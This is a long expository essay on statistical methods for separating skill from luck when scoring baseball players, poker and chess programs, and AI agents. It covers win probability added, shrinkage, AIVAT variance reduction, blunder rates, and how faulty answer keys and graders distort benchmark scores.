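Bill James, another baseball analyst, objects in *Mapping the Fog* that failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that a skill doesn't exist. Cramer's results partly support this objection, because they are compatible with a modest skill as well as with pure luck. His r-squared values correspond to correlations of about 0.19 and 0.23, and with some 60 players in each league, luck alone produces a correlation of 0.25 or more about one time in twenty. In *Clutch Hitting Revisited*, Cramer and Palmer (2008) make a weaker claim than Cramer did in 1977. They say that any such ability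 is too slight to detect or to matter, and that later studies with much more data have repeatedly confirmed this.

### A record of what happened

Studeman calls win probability added (WPA) a "story stat". In his Hardball Times article, a single that scores a runner from second base with two outs in a tie game is worth 0.09 WPA in the first inning and 0.39 in the ninth. Players don't get equal shares of the ninth-inning chances, so he recommends WPA for ranking games and identifying key plays, but not for rating players.

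Clemens defends WPA as a measure of value and uses it when he considers who should be named most valuable player. In his FanGraphs article, he discusses an awkward case in which a player hits two two-run home runs in a 10–9 win, one in the third inning with his team already ahead 5–0 and one in the ninth with it a run behind. If he had missed either one, the team would have lost 9–8, yet WPA gives him almost no credit for the first and a great deal for the second. Clemens replies that nobody knew in the third inning how the game would go. A batter can only raise his team's chance of winning at that moment, and WPA measures how much he raised it. Clemens agrees that WPA is a poor guide to future performance.

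The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. *Meta-Analytics* (Franks, D'Amour and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes crediting a player for a share of his team's success (attribution) from deciding whether to sign him (acquisition). Someone voting on an award can count luck and circumstances as part of what the player contributed, but both are noise to someone deciding whom to sign.

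An evaluator of AI agents faces the same choice. Weighting each action by how much was at stake when the agent took it helps the evaluator find the action that ruined a task. But the resulting score is a poor guide to which agent to deploy, because it depends heavily on when a few mistakes happened to occur, and the evaluator needs to know what will happen again.

### Skill in one at-bat and over a season

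Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single at-bat comes from differences in skill between major-league batters. The median guess among 61 psychologists at Yale was 25%, but the right answer is about a third of 1%.

Abelson took .270 as the average chance of a hit, with a standard deviation of .025 between batters. The variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625, and the total variance in a single at-bat, p(1 − p), is 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197. Skill therefore explains about 0.3% of the variance. Even if a manager could choose only between a .320 hitter and a .220 hitter, skill would explain just 1.3%, because the better hitter still fails 68% of the time.

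Skill matters far more over a season than in a single at-bat, because its effects accumulate while luck averages out. The average of n at-bats has 1/n as much variance from luck as a single at-bat, but the same variance from skill. With Abelson's figures, the two are equal after about 314 at-bats, and after 500, skill accounts for 61% of the variance in batting average. Franks and colleagues call this share a measure's discrimination. Abelson adds that skill also accumulates across a team, since scoring usually takes several hits close together.

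The same arithmetic applies to agents that rarely fail. Suppose a group of agents has an average success rate of 99%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between agents. Differences in skill then explain about 0.25% of the variance in scores on a single task, and about 72% of the variance in average scores over 1,000 independent tasks of equal difficulty. A single failure is weak evidence of which agent is better, even though failures account for nearly all the variance in the score.

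### How analysts adapted

One response was WPA/LI, which removes the effect of leverage by dividing each play's WPA by its leverage index before adding up the season's total. Thirty home runs in one-sided games then count for about as much as 30 in tie games. In 2013, Mike Trout led the major leagues in WPA/LI but was ninth in WPA. Tango concluded in the discussion below Appelman's article that WPA/LI and OPS are equally predictive.

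Dividing win probability added (WPA) by the leverage index (LI) causes problems when almost nothing is at stake. In 2008, the index rounded to zero for 1.4% of plays, making the division impossible. Baseball Reference adjusts the index whenever it is 0.20 or lower, using the average WPA/LI for each type of play in those situations.

Other measures give every hit of the same kind the same value. In FanGraphs' *Calculating WAR Using RE24*, Clemens compares one of these, wRC+, with RE24, which accounts for outs and runners but not the score or inning. Leaving out context made wRC+ a better guide to the player, since players' 2022 results explained 28.6% of the variation in their 2023 results, compared with 15.9% for RE24. But RE24 better accounted for the runs that teams actually scored that season, with an r-squared of 0.89 against 0.79 for a context-neutral measure.

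A second response was shrinkage, which moves each player's estimate toward the average of his group, and moves it further the less he has played. If m is the group average, x the player's own average and n the number of results, the simplest version is

estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = n/(n + k)

Here k is the variance due to luck in a single result divided by the variance in skill between players. With Abelson's figures, k is about 314. A batter who hits .320 over his first 100 at-bats gets an estimate of .282, and one who hits .320 over 500 gets .301. As before, the weight w is the share of variance due to skill, so a player's record counts in the estimate only to the extent that it reflects skill.

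*nflWAR* (2018) applies shrinkage to American football. Its model uses the value of each play, in win probability or expected points, to estimate the contributions of the passer, the receiver and the opposing defense together. It pulls each passer's estimate toward the average for passers and each receiver's toward the average for receivers. Shrinkage matters most for receivers, since more than 400 of them shared the passes in 2017 and many had few chances.

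The model assumes that play values are spread roughly symmetrically. The residuals of an agent that succeeds 99% of the time are far from symmetric, so an evaluator would need a model designed for pass-or-fail results. That model would still pull each agent's estimate toward the group average. In the group of agents with an average success rate of 99%, k is about 395, which means the average gets as much weight as 395 observed tasks. An agent that passes its first 100 tasks would get an estimate of 99.2% instead of 100%.

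Analysts also pool seasons, as the league does when it ranks first basemen over five years. This reduces the effect of luck, but it works only if the player's skill stays much the same. Franks and colleagues measure this with "stability", the share of variation not due to chance that comes from lasting differences between players rather than changes between seasons. Pete Alonso was the best receiver at first base in 2024 but has not kept it up since, and a five-year total would hide such a change. Pooling an agent's results from before and after a model update carries the same risk, because the update may have changed how often the agent fails.

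## How expected values are used to score poker and chess agents

Someone evaluating a poker agent knows the exact probability of every card and can use these probabilities to remove much of the luck from the agent's score, so they need fewer hands to find out how good the agent is. Chess has no random deals, but strong chess programs can estimate how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning.

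Suppose two poker players have bet all their chips with one card still to come. One of them has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100, so her expected gain is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60

Neither player has a decision left to make, so the rest of the hand depends only on luck. The evaluator can credit her with her expected result of +60 chips whichever card falls. Over many such hands her average stays the same, but the last card no longer adds a standard deviation of 80 chips to each result.

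The poker player's residuals would be +40 for a win and −160 for a loss. The evaluator discards them because they are pure luck, and keeps the expectation as her score. A fielder's residual does count towards his score, because he has to make the catch himself.

### Why poker results are so noisy

In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. In this two-player form of poker, a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals consider that margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) points out that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulations, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about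 13 big blinds. With that much variation, the average result over 80,000 hands has a standard error of 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, about half of Claudico's loss.

Tests of language models are often much shorter. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six models played 500 hands at each of ten tables. The most successful, Gemini 3 Flash, won an average of 31.8 chips per hand, but the standard deviation between tables was 42.4. An evaluator who watched only one table could easily have seen it lose chips.

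One way to reduce the effect of luck in poker is to deal the same cards twice. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played in pairs, and each pair played every sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. A run of good cards then helps both models. Some luck remains because play diverges as soon as the models act differently, and each pair still played 20,000 hands (900,000 in all). The method also works badly for people, because they remember the cards.

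### Corrections that average zero

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), correct the score for each card dealt. They use a control variate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the score and has a known average. The evaluator subtracts from the score the amount by which this quantity exceeds its average. That amount averages zero, so subtracting it cancels part of the luck without changing the average score.

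To build the control variate, the evaluator needs a value function that estimates how many chips the player will win from each situation. Before a card is dealt, the evaluator averages this estimate over all the cards that could come. After the deal, the evaluator adds that average to the player's score and subtracts the estimate for the actual card.

In the all-in hand, a perfect value function gives +100 after a winning card and −100 after a losing one, and its average over the possible cards is +60. A win then scores 100 + 60 − 100 = 60, and a loss scores −100 + 60 + 100 = 60.

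The value estimates can be wrong without biasing the average score. Suppose the value function gives only +50 and −50, with an average of +30. A win now scores 100 + 30 − 50 = 80 and a loss scores −100 + 30 + 50 = −20. The average is still 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60, but the standard deviation falls only to 40 instead of zero. Evaluators therefore need more hands with a poor value function than with an accurate one, but the result still favors neither player.

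Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hand of poker with fixed bet sizes between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two jacks, and Bob holds a six and a five. Two more sixes appear among the first three shared cards, and Bob wins nine small bets. But Alice was well ahead before those cards came, and in the last round she bet more cautiously than a typical player would have, which saved her the equivalent of two small bets. Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that she outplayed Bob.

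AIVAT extends the correction from cards to the players' choices. Good poker players randomize, such as by bluffing only some of the time, so the action they take on a given hand is partly luck. Suppose a player bluffs a quarter of the time in some situation, and the value function gives 20 chips for bluffing and 12 for checking (declining to bet). The weighted average is 14, so the correction is −6 when she bluffs and +2 when she checks, which averages zero over many hands.

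Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, write the corrected score for a hand as

Y = X + Σₕ [ Σₐ pₕ(a) v(h, a) − v(h, Aₕ) ]

Here X is the number of chips the player won. The outer sum covers every point h at which a card is dealt or a player with a known strategy acts. The probability of outcome a at that point is pₕ(a), the estimated value after it is v(h, a), and Aₕ is the outcome that occurred. Since Aₕ equals a with probability pₕ(a), the average of v(h, Aₕ) is the inner sum, so each bracket averages zero. This holds for any value function that the evaluator fixes before the hand begins. Tuning the function afterwards can make noise look like a significant result.

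Burch and colleagues' full version also replaces X with a weighted average. A player with a known strategy might have made the same bets with many other private cards, so the evaluator calculates the result for each of these possible hands and gives more weight to the hands that the player was more likely to hold and bet that way.

AIVAT requires the card probabilities, which follow from the rules, and the strategy of at least one player. The other player can be a person, or a commercial model whose action probabilities the evaluator can't see. If the evaluator knows neither player's strategy, AIVAT can correct only for the cards dealt.

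How AIVAT scores a rare blunder depends on whose strategy the evaluator knows. Suppose an agent nearly always folds a hopeless hand, but 1% of the time it calls and loses 100 chips. If the evaluator knows these probabilities and has an accurate value function, AIVAT subtracts 1 chip from the agent's score every time the situation arises, so the blunder no longer appears as a rare, large loss. If the evaluator knows only the opponent's strategy, the agent's score still drops by about 100 chips whenever it blunders. Because AIVAT removes much of the other luck, blunders then account for a larger share of the remaining variance.

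### How many hands the corrections save

Burch and colleagues simulated a million hands between two copies of one program. The forced bets were 1 and 2 chips, each player started every hand with 200, and the evaluator knew one player's strategy. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

| Score | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed, relative to raw results |
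|---|---|---|
| Raw chips won | 25.96 | 100% |
| Corrected for cards | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also averaged over possible private hands | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The reduction was almost as large when one copy played a much stronger program. The value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish between most card situations, so a better value function should give a larger reduction.

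In Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.9% with near-perfect value estimates and both players' strategies known. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% when one player was replaced with an agent that called or raised at random and the value estimates were left unchanged.

Li, Chen and Huang report a much larger reduction in variance for language-model agents. They compared raw and corrected results for 71,439 hands that 15 agent configurations played against fixed opponents. The corrections reduced the variance by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54. At the median, 100 corrected hands are as informative as 5,400 raw ones. Better value estimates probably explain much of the difference from the earlier factor of ten, though the agents and stack sizes also differed. They also add a rule for ending a match once the evidence is sufficient.

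### Language models against a near-perfect opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVAT to score language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average in this game, so a perfect player would break even. An agent's average loss therefore shows roughly how far it falls short of perfect play.

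Each model played 5,000 hands. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 3. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, so the three results are too close to rank with confidence. GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, lost 136.2, more than twice as much as an agent that always folded.

Without the corrections, the evaluators would have learned little about the leading models from a test of this length. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand. At that level, the standard error over 5,000 hands would be about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, which is more than GPT-5.3's loss. Playing more hands is expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours and cost $1,915, so ten times as many would have cost about $19,000.

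Some of the models' losses come from misreading their own cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, mistaking two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits or the reverse. The error usually occurred at the start of a hand and carried through to later decisions. Provost and colleagues think such errors likely explain "some, but not all" of the gap to GTO Wizard AI. To explain all of it, each misreading would have to lose the model an average of 8 big blinds. That seems high for a mistake that matters mainly when a player could make a flush (five cards of one suit).

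Other misreadings are more serious. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but misread its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. The paper's system uses ordinary code to describe the situation to the model, then supplies advice that expert players wrote for such situations. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Because the model received the description and the advice together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading the cards correctly.

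The benchmark can't detect mistakes that only an adaptive opponent would exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to anyone who notices the pattern. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents either, so a model can play predictably without losing anything.

Scoring each decision can reveal this weakness. Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-equilibrium strategy would vary its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the language model always took the same action.

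### Scoring chess moves

Chess programs, or engines, evaluate positions in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, convert an engine's evaluation c into a chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

A level position has an expected score of 50%, a lead of one pawn 59%, a lead of six pawns 90% and a lead of seven 93%. As Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* explains, this S-shaped curve makes an error in a level position count for more than an equal loss of centipawns in a won position. Giving up one pawn lowers the expected score by 9 percentage points from a level position but only 3 from a lead of seven pawns.

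A move is an inaccuracy if it lowers Win% by at least 10 points, a mistake if it lowers it by at least 20, and a blunder if it lowers it by at least 30. Kolasani and colleagues give the following rates for three models that each played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

| Model | Engine's best move | Inaccuracies | Mistakes | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.1% | 13.4% | 8.7% | 31.3% |
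| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 10.8% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini (medium reasoning) | 19.5% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

Blunders were not rare events for GPT-4.1-mini, which would make about 12 in 40 moves. At medium reasoning, o4-mini would make fewer than two.

The definition can make a losing player look better than it is. A player whose Win% is below 30, which means being more than about 2.3 pawns behind, can't blunder because it has fewer than 30 points left to lose. Blunder rates also omit failures unrelated to move quality. The 29 models without special training in reasoning lost 72% of their games against the random opponent by failing to follow the instructions for choosing an action or a legal move, and only 3% by checkmate.

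Human players provide a rough comparison. In an analysis reported in Slashdot's *When Chess Players Blunder*, Joe Doliner examined almost 5 million moves from games played in 2014 and found that 67,175, or about 1.3%, worsened the player's position by two pawns or more. The rate would be lower under the stricter definition in *LLM Chess*, because a 30-point drop on the Lichess curve always requires a loss of at least 3.4 pawns. Blunders in Doliner's data tend to halve with every 600 rating points, according to ChessBase's *Grandmaster blunders*. *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves*, a study of very fast online games, finds that weak human players also make large errors often.

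Comparable blunder rates for 2026 models are hard to find, but these models still lose games through single errors. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 learned from its own games and wrote notes and code to prevent a particular knight capture. But its list of prepared opening moves took effect before those checks ran, so it made the capture anyway, worsening its position by 263 centipawns, and lost the game. *Agent Plasticity* classes this move as a blunder. On the Lichess curve, a loss of 263 centipawns lowers the win probability by at most 24 percentage points, so *LLM Chess* would class the move as a mistake at most.

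Models also fail to finish games they have started correctly. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gave 12 language models positions from xiangqi (Chinese chess) with a known route to checkmate. When the models could see the board, they found the engine's first move in 26.1% of trials, compared with 3.3% for a random choice, but they won only 13.9% of the trials that began with that move. GPT-5.5 found the engine's first move in 42.9% of its trials and won 9.0% of them, so scoring only the first move would have made its success rate look nearly five times as high as it was.

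### How much of the loss comes from the worst moves

No published evaluation of poker or chess agents appears to report what share of an agent's total loss comes from its worst decisions. Average centipawn loss, the usual summary in chess, does not show this. Lichess' *Centipawn Loss Distribution* points out that an average of 50 can come from small inaccuracies on almost every move or from one big blunder in an otherwise good game.

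The error rates in *LLM Chess* imply that blunders account for at least 53% of the Win% that o4-mini at medium reasoning loses to blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies. Per 100 moves, it loses at least 126 points to its 4.2 blunders, at most 33 to mistakes and at most 80 to inaccuracies. The same calculation gives a minimum of 61% for o4-mini at low reasoning and 64% for GPT-4.1-mini. Blunders are only 4% of o4-mini's moves at medium reasoning, but nearly a third of GPT-4.1-mini's.

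This estimate leaves out moves that lose fewer than 10 points, which make up 91% of o4-mini's moves at medium reasoning. If those moves lost an average of 2 points each, they would add about 180 points per 100 moves, more than the minimum loss from blunders. Blunders could therefore account for less than half of o4-mini's total loss.

A published standard deviation for GPT-5 also doesn't show whether rare failures dominate its average loss in chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that the model's legal moves on familiar positions lost 26 centipawns on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Since no move can lose less than zero, a standard deviation nearly twice the average means that some moves lost far more than the average, but those moves need not be rare. The same two figures would arise if 22% of the moves lost 120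 centipawns each and the rest lost nothing.

Averages over many games can also make sudden losses look gradual. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tracked each model's chance of winning through its games and averaged the results. The models had about equal chances in the opening, then the weaker ones declined steadily. That decline could come from many small errors, or from single blunders at different points in different games.

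### Counting only bad moves

In the benchmark mage-bench, language models play the card game Magic: The Gathering. Its *Scoring* describes a Blunder Index that counts bad decisions directly. Claude Opus reviews every decision where the player had a choice and labels each blunder as minor, moderate or major, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. The index is the total weight divided by the number of turns, so one major blunder in ten turns gives 0.40. Good moves get no credit, and questionable moves don't count as blunders.

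The index therefore resembles a score against perfect play, but it uses three fixed penalties instead of calculating the loss from each decision. Those penalties affect the ranking, since four minor blunders count the same as one major blunder, which mage-bench defines as one that loses or nearly loses the game.

The index also depends on the judgment of a language model, Claude Opus. According to mage-bench, the model may miss real blunders or flag reasonable plays, and changing its instructions can shift the scores. Evidence from chess supports this concern. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) compared language models' comments on moves with an engine's evaluations and found that the models did not reliably detect bad moves unless they could consult an engine.

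### The position matters more than the player

A blunder count also depends on how many chances to blunder an agent gets. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied this in human chess in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using only positions with six pieces or fewer, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They collected 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by top tournament players.

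The study's main measure of difficulty is a position's blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

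Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. Predictions based on features of the position were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding the ratings and the time to the position's features didn't improve the predictions.

They also fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the expected blunder rate is

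β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these approximate rates.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

An evaluator could score each move by the difference between its actual result and the result such a model predicts. For a top player, a sound move would earn 0.004 points at a blunder potential of 0.3 and 0.083 points at 0.9, about 19 times as much. A blunder would lose nearly a full point at either level.

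Skill predicts blunders better when every player faces the same position. For 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. The models in *LLM Chess* played separate games and faced different positions. Part of the gap between two models' blunder rates could therefore reflect the positions they reached, although reaching safer positions can itself be a skill.

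## What happens when the expectation or the grading is wrong

When an agent rarely fails, a small error in the baseline or the grader can outweigh its true failures. Suppose the baseline assumes a 99.0% chance of success on every task, but average agents succeed 99.5% of the time. An average agent then fails about 5 of 1,000 tasks instead of the expected 10, so it scores +5 when it should score zero. Luck typically moves its total by about 2.2 points, so the 5 points look like skill. Running more tasks makes this worse, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 tasks, the bias would be 50 points and the typical effect of luck about 7.

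The same error would do less harm on a test that average agents pass half the time, because it would still add 5 points per 1,000 tasks, but luck would move the total by about 16.

Errors of this size are easy to make. If the true average is 99.5% and the evaluator estimates it from 100 reference runs, the estimate will typically be off by 0.7 percentage points, or 7 points per 1,000 tasks.

The error doesn't affect the gap between two agents that attempt the same tasks. The evaluator's only mistake is to conclude that either agent is better than average. If one agent attempts 2,000 tasks and the other 400, the bias adds 10 points to one total and 2 to the other, but dividing each total by the number of tasks makes the bias equal for both.

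Averaging doesn't help when the agents face different tasks and the baseline is wrong for only some of them. Suppose one customer-service agent handles refunds, where the baseline is half a percentage point too low, and another handles changes of address, where it is correct. If both agents are average, the first would finish 5 points ahead after 1,000 tasks each, and the evaluator would credit it with skill it doesn't have.

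### How uncertain a win probability is

Scoring single steps requires a baseline for every situation an agent can reach, which is much harder to estimate than one success rate. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) measured this difficulty in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* by inventing a form of football simple enough that they could calculate the true win probabilities exactly. The ball starts at midfield and moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays. A team scores when the ball reaches its opponent's end, and a coin toss settles a tie. They trained a standard machine-learning model on 4,101 simulated games and compared its estimates with the true probabilities.

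All 56 plays in a game share one final result, so they contain much less information than 56 separate results would. The model was only as accurate as one trained on half as much data with independent results. The ranges around its estimates had to average 6.3 percentage points wide to contain the true probability 90% of the time. Its bias was worst early in the game, when large leads are rare and the final result is still far off. The steps of an agent's run also share one result, so a model that predicts an agent's success has the same problem.

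*Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) examines fourth-down decisions in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can try to gain the remaining distance, kick for three points or punt the ball to its opponent. Analysts judge coaches by whether they choose the option with the highest estimated win probability. To test how much those estimates depend on the particular games in the data, the researchers resampled 16 seasons of games 101 times, refitted their model each time and counted how often each option had the highest estimated win probability.

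In one 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind and needed three yards. In the original model, going for it gave a win probability 1.1 percentage points higher than kicking, but in 44% of the refitted models, kicking gave the higher probability. The 90% interval for the gain from going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points. Another analyst had estimated the gain at 3.6 percentage points and called going for it a strong recommendation.

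Brill and colleagues called a best choice confident when at least 83% of their refitted models agreed on it, which happened in only 48% of fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022. They classed 27% as uncertain and argue that analysts shouldn't penalize a coach for an uncertain decision, however large the estimated loss. Coaches still showed a clear fault in the confident cases. They chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. The true uncertainty is larger than these figures show, because refitting a model to resampled data can't detect an error in how the model itself works.

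Errors of a few percentage points matter little when an evaluator is looking for blunders. In the chair negotiation, revealing that no other supplier had made a bid lost the agent 40 points. But a correct step in the 50-step task raised the chance of success by only about a tenth of a point, far too little to measure with a model this accurate. The errors also move credit between steps without changing the total for the run. If the model's estimate after one step is too high, that step gets too much credit and the next gets too little.

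### A value function tuned on the results

AIVAT, which removes luck from poker scores with corrections that average zero, gives correct scores on average even with a poor value function. That guarantee fails if the evaluator chooses the function after seeing the hands. In the earlier example, a player has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips on the last card. If the value function rates the losing card 1,000 chips above the winning one, the correction adds 200 chips when she wins and subtracts 800 when she loses, which averages zero. But an evaluator who already knows that she won can choose this function to add 200 chips to her score. If she lost, the evaluator can reverse the values to add 800.

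In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) did this systematically with the published records of Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands of poker against five people at a time. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every situation that the corrections used, then had an optimizer choose the numbers.

In the first experiment, the optimizer minimized the variance of the scores. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors between 2.5 and 11.3. Poker players consider a win rate of 10 immense, and the players can't all win, because the chips each player wins come from the others.

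In the second experiment, the optimizer directly targeted the t-statistic, which is a player's average score divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. Pluribus won with a t-statistic of 93 under one set of numbers and lost with −95 under another. Kim and Sandholm could show every player both winning and losing on the same hands. The weakest of these 28 results had a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the player had no real advantage or disadvantage) below 10⁻⁶³.

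Their rule is to fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct. Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands in raw chips, with a standard error of 8.8. The original AIVAT analysis estimated that it won 4.8 per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

An evaluator with no earlier data can divide the hands into ten parts and score each part with a function trained on the other nine. Kim and Sandholm tried this with a value function that also estimates its own uncertainty. At first the standard error was 9.9, higher than for the raw results. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain values reduced it to 7.5, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. This weighting can bias the average, but the estimated bias was only 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

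Evaluators of other agents have similar freedom if they choose the difficulty estimates, drop tasks or excuse failures after seeing the scores. When two agents differ by three failures in 1,000 tasks, excusing four of the worse agent's failures reverses the ranking.

### When the grader fails a correct answer

Suppose an agent fails 1% of its runs, and the grader catches all of these failures but also wrongly fails 1% of the successes. In 1,000 runs, the grader records 10 real failures and about 10 successes wrongly marked as failures, so about half of the recorded failures are errors by the grader. The same error rate has little effect on the score of an agent that fails often.

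| True failure rate | True failures per 1,000 runs | False failures per 1,000 runs | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

False failures also make agents look more alike. If one agent truly fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, this grader records about 2.0% and 1.5%. The first agent fails twice as often but appears to fail only a third more often. The ranking can even reverse if the grader's error rate differs between agents. Suppose the grader wrongly fails only 0.2% of the first agent's successes because of how that agent formats its answers. The first agent's recorded failure rate is then about 1.2%, lower than the better agent's 1.5%.

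In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked how common false failures are on older tests that models had nearly mastered. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One question describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key has 2. The researchers corrected wrong answers in the key and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions.

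In eight of the 14 benchmarks where the comparison was possible, more than half of the models' recorded errors came from faults in the benchmark. The share was 77% for SVAMP, which has simple arithmetic problems, and 48% for GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems. It was only 5% for a set of high-school math questions and zero for two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would make fewer real mistakes on the same questions, so benchmark faults would probably account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

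The false failures had hidden real ones, which anyone who dismissed the last few errors on a nearly solved test as noise would have missed. For example, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, and answered that a school trip needed 738 buses when it needed 737. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

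Agent benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

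That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500, and the best model at the time failed about 95. Models sometimes pass a flawed problem, so the flaws may explain fewer than 82 of those failures. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning contained information memorized from the release notes of the software it was repairing, including a parameter that the tests required.

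OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a top score of 80.3% on that benchmark. The best model therefore failed fewer than 20% of the tasks and must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass, so correcting the grader could lower scores as well as raise them.

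More runs don't remove this kind of error, because a flawed task can fail correct answers every time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service. On average, 13 models passed all five attempts on 20.8% of the 50 tasks and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the flawed ones.

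The agent's answer can also be better than the expert's. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in every case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Each mistake left in the answer key would have lowered its score by two percentage points, as much as its one remaining failure did.

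Evaluators tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own grading. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let incorrect work pass. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They recommend checking the benchmark whenever several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the expected answer, though the models may also have made the same mistake.

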